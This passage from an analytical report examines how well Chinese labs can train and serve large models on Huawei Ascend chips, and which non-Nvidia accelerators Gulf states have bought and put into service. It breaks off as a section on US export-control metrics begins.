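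The harder work is in the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A fast kernel closely fits the layout of one chip. *ENEC* (2026) reports that each of the Ascend 910B2's 24 cores has one unit for matrix multiplication and two vector units for other operations. A vector unit works from a local buffer of about 192 kilobytes, so the kernel has to cut its data into pieces that fit. Programmers can't simply translate a kernel tuned for Nvidia's layout, so they have to rewrite it, often in Ascend C, Huawei's C++-based language for kernels.

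How fast code runs on Huawei's chips can depend on details of the hardware. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested an Ascend 950PR that appeared to have 56 vector units. When they split a memory test into 56 blocks, the delay was 182 nanoseconds. With 64 blocks it rose to 391, probably because the last eight had to wait for a second round. A kernel that divides its work into 64 parts would leave most of the units idle in that round. Huawei also makes versions of the 950 with different numbers of cores, so the best division varies between them.

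PyTorch can generate many kernels automatically on Nvidia's chips. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, found that this feature didn't work on Ascend, so operations without a ready-made kernel ran in a slower mode.

A ported model can also run without an error message and still give wrong answers. Chips round numbers and add them in different orders, so their results rarely match exactly, and developers have to tell harmless differences from faults. When Yu split a DeepSeek model between two groups of Ascend chips, the software merged several streams of numbers at the boundary and then copied the result back into each stream, making them identical. This corrupted the output without stopping the program. Yu recommends comparing the results layer by layer with those of a version known to be correct. For training, *TrainBridge* (2026) sets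 a stricter test, requiring a small language model moved from Nvidia chips to Ascend to reach the same level of error at the same training step.

Large training runs also require coordinating thousands of chips and recovering when one fails. Developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and restart from it after a failure. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one failure every 11 hours on 8,192 chips, a team that saves every hour and needs 30 minutes to restart would lose about 9% of its time. Faults that are hard to diagnose waste more time. Yu's Ascend system sometimes stopped with memory errors inside Huawei's compiled kernels, which Yu couldn't trace. A separate program checked the system every 30 seconds and restarted it if it had stopped. Such interruptions are tolerable for inference on 16 chips, but in training one failed chip can hold up thousands of others.

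### The training record

Huawei has given the most detailed account of training a large model on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a language model with 718 billion weights, trained on about 6,000 of these chips. They reached 30% of their peak speed, counting only the arithmetic the model required, up from an initial 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. Better software thus got nearly 60% more work from each chip. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that rate, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days.

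Much of the gain came from reducing the time chips spent waiting for one another. Sending each token to the right experts within the model creates heavy traffic between servers. The team copied tokens between servers, then sorted them over the faster links inside each server, while the chips worked on other calculations. The team had also split the model's layers among 16 groups of chips that work in sequence, and better scheduling cut the share of time these groups spent idle from 19% to 10.5%. To save memory on the chips, the team recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them and moved others to the servers' ordinary memory.

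The team also designed the model for the chip. They narrowed the possible designs to about 10,000, simulated their speed on Ascend and chose the fastest. The model's dimensions are multiples of 256, so the data divides evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that Ascend's matrix unit multiplies. A developer moving an existing model to Ascend can't choose its design this way and might not reach 30%. Huawei says that the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1, but Huawei built the model and wants to sell the chips.

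DeepSeek had much less success in the same year when it tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The Financial Times first reported this in August 2025, citing unnamed sources. The two cases are compatible, since Huawei's engineers could choose a model to suit their chips and software, while DeepSeek had its own design and a schedule to keep.

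By June 2026, a team led by Huawei had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The team adjusted all of the model's weights, according to the Shenzhen government, as reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 26 terabytes for this model, which would fill 200 of the chips before they stored any intermediate results. The work therefore shows that Ascend's software can divide up and update a model of that size. It's a weaker test of whether a much larger cluster could run for the weeks or months that pre-training takes. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

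| Model | Developer | Weights | Chips | Work done on Chinese chips | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | Huawei | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascends | Full training | Huawei |
| R2, 2025 | DeepSeek | | Ascend | Training, not completed | Unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek model, 2026 | Huawei-led team | 1.6 trillion | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training | Shenzhen government |
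| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | Meituan | | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Full training | State media |
| Xing4.1-Preview, 2026 | China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Full training | Media reports |
| V5, 2027 | DeepSeek | | Ascend 950 | Training, planned | Unnamed sources |

The claims about LongCat and Xing4.1 come from *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. China Telecom showed the computing status of its training cluster on a three-day livestream in November, which makes its claim about Xing4.1 more credible. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adapted the model to Ascend's relatively weak vector units and raised training speed by 15% to 30%. But training Xing4.1 takes much less arithmetic per token than training MiniMax's M4, because Xing4.1 uses about 17 billion weights for each token and M4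 uses about 66 billion.

If the report is accurate, the most important case is Meituan, a food-delivery company that also develops AI models. It used six times as many chips as China Telecom and reportedly finished in June, the month when Shen knew of no top model pre-trained on Chinese chips. Meituan may be an exception, depending partly on whether LongCat-2.0 counts as a top model. Chi and Xu don't give the share of peak speed that the 50,000 chips achieved, which would show how efficiently Meituan used them.

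Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is one of China's leading developers. It announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, on Ascend. This shows that the company can use Ascend for training, but training an image generator is usually a much smaller job than training a flagship language model.

DeepSeek's V5 would be a clearer test, because outsiders could compare it with DeepSeek's earlier models. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to use Ascend chips to a Chinese report citing several industry sources. The plan could change, as it did with R2. The 950's support for FP8 should help this time, but DeepSeek would be among the first to train on the new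 chip at scale.

### Running finished models

Chinese chips have a much stronger record in inference. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, ran DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei's 384-chip supernode and compared its speed per chip with published results for the Nvidia H100.

| Measure | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading requests (prefill), tokens per second | 5,655 | 6,288 |
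| Writing answers (decode), tokens per second | 1,943 | 2,172 |
| Prefill speed per trillion operations of peak speed | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Decode speed per trillion operations of peak speed | 1.29 | 1.10 |

The Ascend's peak 8-bit speed is about 24% lower than the H100's, but it was only about 10% slower at both tasks because its software used a larger share of its peak speed. On 16 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, the model scored about the same as DeepSeek's own service, so the 8-bit integers that Zuo and colleagues used made its answers little worse.

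The comparison isn't controlled. Other engineers produced the Nvidia results, and in the decode test each H100 handled 128 requests at once while each Ascend handled 96. The 46 authors work for Huawei and SiliconFlow, a company that provides AI computing services, and few customers could put that much expertise into one model. Each chip's total output also fell sharply when users needed faster replies. When Zuo and colleagues cut the time allowed for each token from 50 milliseconds to 15, each chip produced 538 tokens a second.

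Yu's study gives a better idea of what an ordinary customer might face. Yu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both worked, and the version that reads images matched the reference scores on two standard tests. But Yu first had to make 12 changes to the source code of Huawei's inference software and turn off several features meant to increase speed. One service performed best with about four streams of requests at a time. With six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its former speed and total output fell.

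Yu blames Huawei's kernels and scheduling software for this limit. That may be right, but Yu didn't run the same service on Nvidia chips, so the study can't show how much of the problem is specific to Ascend. It also covers only one version of fast-changing software and two unusually demanding models. So Yu's conclusion that engineers' time costs more than the hardware may not apply to simpler models, or to companies that run one model on thousands of chips and can spread the engineering cost across them.

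On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chi and Xu report that DeepSeek's service typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds, although requests averaged 98,000 tokens. At the speed in Zuo and colleagues' test, one Ascend 910C would need about 17 seconds to read a request that long. DeepSeek probably divides the work among many chips and reuses stored results for text it has already processed.

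Each Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. At that rate, even a 950DT costing 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in 88 days, although DeepSeek also pays for servers, electricity and staff, and not every hour will be as busy. The figures come from DeepSeek, but they suggest that inference on Ascend can make commercial sense.

Zhipu also runs models on Chinese chips at large scale. In August it announced that GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 300 billion weights, was running entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), an article on a Chinese state website. The model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on an index of general ability. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Zhipu had finished building a one-gigawatt-class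 data centre with only Chinese chips a month earlier. Neither announcement shows which chips Zhipu used to pre-train its language models.

### Who still trains on Nvidia chips

AI labs seldom disclose which chips they train on, and a Chinese company that names Nvidia may draw attention from regulators in Washington and Beijing. The evidence is therefore uneven, and some of it shows only that a company bought or wanted the chips.

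DeepSeek is the best-documented case. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to its technical report, and returned to Nvidia after the reported R2 failure. According to TechNode, its models since then have used Ascend primarily for inference, so DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia's chips too.

The best evidence of training abroad is a Financial Times report from November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Renting chips abroad was generally legal at the time, before the American rule of November 2026. The report is more than a year old, so it doesn't show which chips the two companies use for their current models. Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, and describe this as experience for larger runs later.

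| Laboratory | Evidence that it trains on Nvidia chips | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own report on V3, the reported return to Nvidia after R2, and Ascend's limited role since | Strong for V3, moderate for V4 |
| ByteDance | Reported training in Southeast Asia and about 10,000 H200s delivered by August 2026 | Moderate |
| Alibaba | Reported training in Southeast Asia and Beijing's offer to consider its requests for training chips | Moderate |
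| Tencent | About 10,000 H200s delivered by August 2026 and large orders for other Nvidia chips | Moderate for the company, weak for any particular model |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | No top model known in June 2026 to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips | Weak and indirect |
| Meituan | None for LongCat-2.0, which it reportedly trained on Chinese chips | |

Epoch AI concludes that Chinese laboratories are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. The evidence supports this for the largest companies, but it doesn't show that they couldn't train without Nvidia. A laboratory that can get both may choose Nvidia because a failed training run would waste months, even if Ascend chips would probably have worked.

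### Will forced use improve CANN?

Epoch AI argues that Chinese laboratories could improve CANN as Nvidia's most demanding customers improved CUDA. The laboratories are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to get more from each chip, and export controls push more of their work onto Ascend. Each fault they find and Huawei fixes makes the next customer's work easier.

Huawei's developer numbers look small for building leading models. Its AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). More than 370 customers had received its supernodes, which works out to about 14 active developers per customer. Nvidia says millions of developers use its platform, but companies define a developer differently. Many people who run a PyTorch model on Ascend may also never use CANN directly.

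The number matters less if a few skilled teams write the kernels that everyone else uses. In September, DeepSeek released tools for Ascend with Huawei's help, including DeepGEMM-Ascend for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for sending tokens between a model's experts, and FlashMLA for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Other teams can reuse and modify this code, as Huxiu points out, so they don't each have to solve the same problems. Without shared tools, Huawei would have to send engineers to each new customer, as it did for R2.

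DeepSeek's feedback may also reach Huawei's chip designers. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) reports that DeepSeek is working closely with Huawei to influence future chips. Most of the benefit would come in later chip generations.

Analysts disagree about how far this process has gone. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Both views may be right, but for different users. DeepSeek can write its own kernels and call on Huawei's engineers, so gaps in CANN affect it less. Yu had neither advantage and needed 12 patches as recently as July. Forced use is probably improving CANN for large laboratories first, and smaller users will benefit as the fixes spread.

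AI models could speed this up by doing some of the work of scarce kernel engineers. In *TrainBridge*, AI agents move five training programs from Nvidia chips to the Ascend 910C, then make them faster using evidence from how Nvidia's compiler handles the same programs. The agents can try many versions of a kernel and check each one for speed and correct results, so an expert doesn't have to judge every attempt. Huawei's developer community has published a toolkit for such agents. *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026), which covers converting models for several makers' chips, cites this toolkit.

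These experiments make having few developers less of a handicap, but they don't yet show that agents can manage a leading training run. *TrainBridge* used one to eight chips, while some faults appear only when thousands of chips have been running for days, and each attempt to reproduce one ties up an expensive cluster. The same methods also help AMD and Google win customers from Nvidia, so they make developers less dependent on CUDA without giving Huawei a particular advantage over Nvidia's other rivals.

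Better software also can't fully make up for Chinese laboratories' shortage of chips. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's M4 model only 50 out of 100 when it was presented in December. He said limited computing power had been the main constraint in building the model, even after a redesign made it 55 times as efficient as two months earlier.

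## Which non-Nvidia chips have the Gulf states paid for, and which are running?

Gulf buyers have paid for accelerators from Cerebras, Groq and AMD, three American rivals of Nvidia. Groq's and AMD's chips have gone into service in Saudi Arabia, while the first machine Cerebras built with its Emirati partner is in California. The non-Nvidia chips now in the Gulf probably draw tens of megawatts (MW). Announced plans come to about 1,200 MW, most of it for AMD chips.

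### The buyers and what they want

The main customer in Abu Dhabi is G42, a company that develops AI models and builds data centres. In 2024, G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded MGX to invest in AI. Much of MGX's money ends up paying for Nvidia chips because it has mainly backed AI developers and data centres, including OpenAI and its Stargate project.

Saudi Arabia's money comes from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund with about $1 trillion, and from the oil company Saudi Aramco. Aramco brought Groq to the kingdom in 2024. In May 2025, the PIF launched Humain, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, to combine the country's AI investments in one company, Semafor reported. Aramco owns 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has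 bought shares in chip start-ups.

Humain wants to sell computing power worldwide and hopes to supply 6% of all AI computing by 2034, which Fortune (2025) noted would make it the third-largest provider after the United States and China. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work* reports that Saudi government and industry also wanted the Groq cluster so that they could use AI without their data leaving the country.

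Abu Dhabi's investments have also earned it some goodwill in Washington. Jacob Helberg, a senior American official for economic diplomacy, told members of Congress that the Emiratis had rescued Cerebras from near collapse. Bargaining power is harder to document because buyers rarely discuss their negotiations. But news reports in August 2025 said G42 was talking to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about supplying chips for part of a huge campus in Abu Dhabi, where Nvidia already had the first large order.

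### G42 and Cerebras

A GPU, the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell, repeatedly fetches a model's weights from separate stacks of HBM. Cerebras, founded in California in 2015, makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into dies. It spreads memory among the chip's arithmetic circuits, so data travels a much shorter distance. The chip is 58 times the size of the leading GPU, and Cerebras says it runs many models up to 15 times as fast as GPU systems (Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing).

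Every wafer has flaws. At the illustrative rate used earlier of one flaw per 1,000 square millimetres, a Cerebras chip would have about 46, so the company builds in spare circuits and routes data around the bad ones. The larger drawback for customers is limited memory. The current chip has 44 gigabytes, less than a sixth as much as an Nvidia B300, so a large model needs many wafers.

Cerebras nearly failed in 2022, when it lost $177.7 million on revenue of $24.6 million and was cutting staff. According to *كيف حول الاستثمار الإماراتي شركة خاسرة إلى جوهرة تكنولوجية في أمريكا؟* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan based on Cerebras' filings, G42 provided $65.1 million, or 83%, of Cerebras' revenue in 2023. In 2024 G42 paid $300 million in advance so that Cerebras could pay its hardware suppliers. It also agreed to buy, or find others to buy, about $1.43 billion of systems and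 installation services by the end of 2025.

Al Bayan gives G42 all the credit for the recovery. An Emirati paper might be expected to favor an Emirati company, but Cerebras' accounts largely support the claim. Cerebras' operations brought in $311 million in cash in the first half of 2024, nearly all of it from G42's advance payment.

Cerebras may have sold the Emirates much less hardware than the promised $1.43 billion. In 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi supplied 62% of Cerebras' revenue and G42 another 24%, together about $440 million, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. Cerebras' revenue from all its customers in 2024 was about $290 million. Even if all the 2024 revenue had come from the Emirates, Cerebras would have recorded only about half of the promised purchases by the deadline.

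G42 owns little of Cerebras. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that G42 bought a 1% stake for $40 million in 2021. That stake would be worth about $230 million at the $23 billion valuation that Futurum Group used. In 2024, G42 agreed to buy another 22.9 million shares for $335 million. An American national security review of G42's ties to Cerebras delayed the stock listing that year, and Tom's Hardware still put the stake at 1% when Cerebras filed again in 2026, so the larger purchase may not have gone through.

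The sales figures also don't show how much of the hardware reached the Emirates. G42 and Cerebras planned a network of nine supercomputers called Condor Galaxy and built the first in Santa Clara, California. They used it to train Jais, an Arabic language model. This let G42 use a large machine without exporting it, but added no computing capacity in the Gulf.

Cerebras no longer depends on the Emirates. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy 750 MW of Cerebras systems in a deal worth more than $20 billion. By November, after another deal with Microsoft, Cerebras had $26.1 billion in future revenue commitments, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026). G42's entire 2024 commitment would be about 5% of that. G42's money kept Cerebras in business as an independent rival to Nvidia until larger customers arrived, and G42 now has to compete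 with those customers for Cerebras's output.

### What became of Groq

Saudi Arabia also bet early on Groq, a small American chip designer. Groq's chip, the LPU (language processing unit), keeps the model's weights in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the logic die. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) explains that this cuts delays, which makes the chip good at decode.

SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, however, and the first LPU has only 230 megabytes of it. Holding a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes more than 300 LPUs, while a single B300 can hold four copies. Groq can still compete because it serves many users with each group of chips and doesn't have to buy HBM. Cerebras' chips don't need HBM either, so both companies can add to the world's supply of AI chips when HBM is short, while AMD, whose chips use it, can't.

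In September 2024, Aramco and Groq announced a data centre in Saudi Arabia with 19,000 of Groq's LPU chips. They were considering expanding it to 200,000, according to The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*. Groq flew in hundreds of racks that December, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia*, and installed them in the eastern city of Dammam. The 19,000 chips have roughly the arithmetic speed of 7,000 Nvidia H100s but only as much memory as 15 Nvidia B300s.

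In February 2025 the kingdom promised much more, committing $1.5 billion for additional LPU systems from Groq (Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025)). Groq expected the money during 2025 and had the American licences it needed to ship to Dammam, according to The Star's *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025), a Reuters report. That May, Humain chose Groq for its inference work, and by August it was using Groq's chips to offer OpenAI's open models (Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI's new models with Groq* (2025)).

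The expansion seems to have stalled at about the same time. In mid-2025 Groq cut its revenue forecast for the year by about $1.5 billion, to $500 million. DQIndia cites Korean industry sources who thought the Saudi contract had probably been delayed, and a report that Saudi Arabia had started importing Nvidia and AMD chips after signing with Groq. Those chips competed with Groq's for space in the region's data centres. The cut is about the size of the Saudi commitment, so a delay to that contract is a plausible explanation, but Groq didn't confirm it.

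On 24 December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its leaders, including the founder, Jonathan Ross, and the president, Sunny Madra. One of Groq's investors valued the deal at $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). That was nearly three times Groq's last valuation, about $7 billion. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can keep using its designs and license them to others. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, wrote that this structure "may keep the fiction of competition alive", according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025).

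Events in 2026 largely support Rasgon's view. In March, Nvidia introduced the Groq 3 LPU, which it sells in racks of 256 for use beside its Rubin GPUs. In *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding*, Deutscher (2026) explains that the GPUs handle attention and the LPUs handle the feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model has learned.

Groq has become a cloud company. It raised $650 million in June and another $350 million in August, in a round that Nvidia plans to join. It is filling its data centres with Nvidia's LPU racks. In August it had 57 MW of capacity across 13 sites, and it hopes to pass 200 MW in 2027.

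Groq's data centre in Dammam is probably still running. Its June announcement listed the Middle East among the regions where it operates data centres (Groq, 2026). The licence doesn't stop the old LPUs from working, but anyone who wants to add newer ones now has to buy them from Nvidia.

Saudi Arabia had Groq as an alternative to Nvidia for about a year after the cluster started. The kingdom got a working installation and some experience running models on it, but not a lasting second supplier. Its $1.5 billion commitment couldn't have secured one, because the money was for equipment and gave the kingdom no vote on a sale of Groq. G42's 1% stake in Cerebras wouldn't let it block a similar deal either. Cerebras may be safer because it is publicly listed and has far more orders than Groq had, but most of those orders come from American companies.

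### Humain's deals with AMD, Amazon and Qualcomm

AMD has become Nvidia's most important rival in the Gulf. In May 2025, Humain planned to install up to 500 MW of AMD equipment, worth about $10 billion, and the same amount of Nvidia equipment over five years, according to SemiAnalysis. That November, Humain, AMD and the network-equipment maker Cisco announced a joint venture to build up to 1,000 MW by 2030. The Information's *Saudi Arabia, Looking Homeward in AI Buildout, Taps Cisco and AMD* described the venture as part of a shift in Humain's spending towards Saudi Arabia.

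Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the venture's first systems were serving customers by the end of August 2026. Customers rent AMD's MI355X chips to train models as well as run them. These chips have the same memory capacity and bandwidth as Nvidia's B300. This makes them a more direct substitute for Nvidia's chips than an LPU or a Cerebras wafer, neither of which is a general-purpose GPU.

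The companies didn't say how many chips they installed or how many megawatts the installation uses, so it could be anything from a few racks to a large cluster. It is probably well short of the original plan to start with 100 MW of the newer MI450 in 2026. The partners now expect chips from that generation, the MI400 series, to come online in the second half of 2027, with up to 250 MW of capacity. Humain's latest Nvidia deal implies about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the power for other equipment. At that rate, 250 MW would power about 80,000 AMD chips.

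Amazon could bring its Trainium chips to Riyadh. vision2030.pages.dev, an unofficial guide to Saudi projects, describes a $5 billion "AI Zone" where Amazon and Humain would install up to 150,000 accelerators, a mix of Nvidia chips and Trainiums. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that at the end of August 2026 the two companies promised up to 50 MW there by 2028. That would power about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs, or more Trainiums, which each use less electricity. Either the partners have scaled back the project or most of it will come after 2028.

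Humain's least certain deal is with Qualcomm, best known for phone chips. The two companies signed a non-binding memorandum in May 2025, and Humain later set a target of up to 200 MW of Qualcomm systems starting in 2026. Qualcomm's AI200 avoids the HBM shortage by using LPDDR memory, as Huawei's 950PR appears to do. There is public evidence that Humain plans to buy the systems, but none that any are running.

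### Qatar's stakes, and who makes the chips

The Qatar Investment Authority has instead invested in two American start-ups that design inference chips. It joined a $275 million funding round for d-Matrix in November 2025 and a $230 million round for Positron in February 2026. It was one of several investors in each round, so it contributed only part of these amounts. The stakes don't guarantee Qatar a supply of chips, and the fund can profit from them even if no chips reach the country.

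| Buyer and supplier | Shares | Ordered or promised | Running | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Cerebras | 1%, for $40 million; $335 million more agreed | About $1.43 billion by the end of 2025 | Condor Galaxy, starting in California | Nine supercomputers in all |
| Saudi Arabia and Groq | | $1.5 billion | 19,000 LPUs in Dammam, probably still in use | Up to 200,000 LPUs |
| Humain and AMD | Joint venture that includes Cisco | | MI355X systems, number not disclosed | Up to 250 MW from 2027 and 1,000 MW by 2030 |
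| Humain and Qualcomm | | Non-binding memorandum | | Up to 200 MW |
| Qatar Investment Authority with d-Matrix and Positron | Small stakes | | | |

No Gulf state designs or manufactures its own AI accelerators. Abu Dhabi comes closest because Mubadala has long been the majority owner of GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker with factories in the United States, Germany and Singapore. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first LPU on a 14-nanometre process, so Abu Dhabi had a financial interest in the chips that Saudi Arabia installed in Dammam. But it stopped developing 7-nanometre technology in 2018 and can't make today's leading accelerators. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, once spoke of making LPUs in Saudi Arabia, but MEED noted that he gave no scope, capacity or timeline.

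### The non-Nvidia share in megawatts

Nvidia's business in the Gulf has also grown. In October 2026, Humain announced plans to add up to 84 MW of Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the first of this capacity would arrive in the fourth quarter and the rest in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer is to use 50 MW of it. xAI has agreed to build a data center of at least 500 MW with Humain (SceneNow's *xAI & Humain to Build Large-Scale GPU Data Centre Network in KSA*).

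The biggest Nvidia project is Stargate UAE, a 1,000 MW data centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. The campus could eventually reach 5,000 MW. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026.

| Supplier and project | Running | Next stage | Largest announced figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, Dammam | About 6 to 10 MW, estimated | | |
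| AMD, Humain | Not disclosed | Up to 250 MW, second half of 2027 | 1,000 MW by 2030 |
| Qualcomm, Humain | | | 200 MW |
| Nvidia, Humain | Not disclosed | Up to 84 MW, late 2026 and 2027 | At least 500 MW, with xAI |
| Nvidia, Stargate UAE | | 200 MW, planned for 2026 | 1,000 MW |

The estimate for Dammam assumes that each LPU, with its share of the server and network, draws 300 to 500 watts. If AMD's first systems draw 5 to 50 MW, which is only a guess, the two suppliers together have roughly 10 to 60 MW. That would be about 5% to 25% of the combined total if Stargate UAE's first 200 MW opened on time. The true share is probably towards the lower end, because this total leaves out Nvidia chips elsewhere in the Gulf. Any Cerebras systems in the Emirates would raise the share slightly.

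Nvidia's rivals have a much larger share of planned capacity. AMD accounts for 47% of the next stage in the table, and AMD and Qualcomm together account for 44% of the largest announced figures. Saudi Compute, an unofficial tracker, lists 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years among Humain's plans. If Humain buys them, they would need nearly 1,900 MW, and the 44% would fall to about 30%. All these figures are upper limits that companies chose for announcements, and the Groq example shows how far such figures can be from what gets built. Whether AMD's 250 MW opens in 2027 will be a better test, because the non-Nvidia share will stay small without it.

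The whole Gulf build-out is also still small by world standards. At the 8-bit speeds given earlier, 27,000 Nvidia GPUs would equal about 60,000 H100s if all were B300s and 230,000 if all were Rubins. That is between 0.3% and a little over 1% of the world's AI computing power as of May 2026. Humain is aiming for 6% of the world total, which is growing quickly.

### What slows construction

Groq brought its racks in Dammam online in eight days, so installing chips can be quick once a building has power and cooling. Providing those takes most of the time. In 2025, Humain expected to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam with up to 100 MW each in the second quarter of 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. It now has much larger plans, which require grid connections.

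On 8 November 2026, Humain signed two loans with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. One provides up to $293 million for GPUs that use about 25 MW, and the other provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1,000 MW. Nexithon Technologies concludes that the bottleneck is moving from chips to electricity connections. That is probably right about what delays projects, but chips are still by far the larger expense. At the price of Humain's 2025 plan with AMD, 1,000 MW of equipment would cost about $20 billion, more than 50 times the grid loan.

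Finance could therefore also become a constraint, even for a country with a trillion-dollar fund. The two loans use just over half of a financing framework that Humain and the infrastructure fund agreed in January. At the same rate of lending per megawatt, Humain would have to borrow about $12 billion to fill 1,000 MW with GPUs. Such loans are easier to get when customers commit early. Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1,500 MW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius may take half of that first stage but has so far signed only a preliminary agreement (Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*).

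Cooling costs more in the Gulf because summer temperatures can pass 45°C and fresh water is scarce. The newest accelerators also need liquid cooling, which older data centres often lack. Skilled staff are another concern. The Saudi communications ministry's guide for investors, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (MCIT, 2026), has chapters on training workers, land and permits, and reducing costs. Amazon has promised to train 100,000 Saudis in cloud computing and AI. Electricity has been a clearer obstacle to particular projects than either cooling or staffing.

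In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon. All three served Amazon's ordinary cloud business. The attacks showed how hard it is to protect data centres, which are large, fixed and full of equipment that takes months to replace.

Investment continued after the attacks. At the end of August, Amazon still expected to open its first group of Saudi data centres in December, and Humain was going ahead with its plans at Oxagon. The conflict may have contributed to delays such as the MI400 systems' move to 2027, but problems with chip supply, construction or electricity could explain them equally well. Higher insurance costs and more cautious foreign customers may matter more than the physical damage, especially for Humain, which plans to earn much of its income from companies that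 could rent computing power elsewhere.

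## Can the Gulf states escape American control over their chip supply?

The Gulf states can't escape American control at present. The accelerators they buy from Nvidia's rivals fall under the same US export rules as Nvidia's own, and Huawei makes too few chips to replace them. The UAE has won much easier terms since 2025, but apparently more through investment and military cooperation than through its choice of chips.

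### How US rules measure a chip

BIS decides whether an accelerator needs a licence mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

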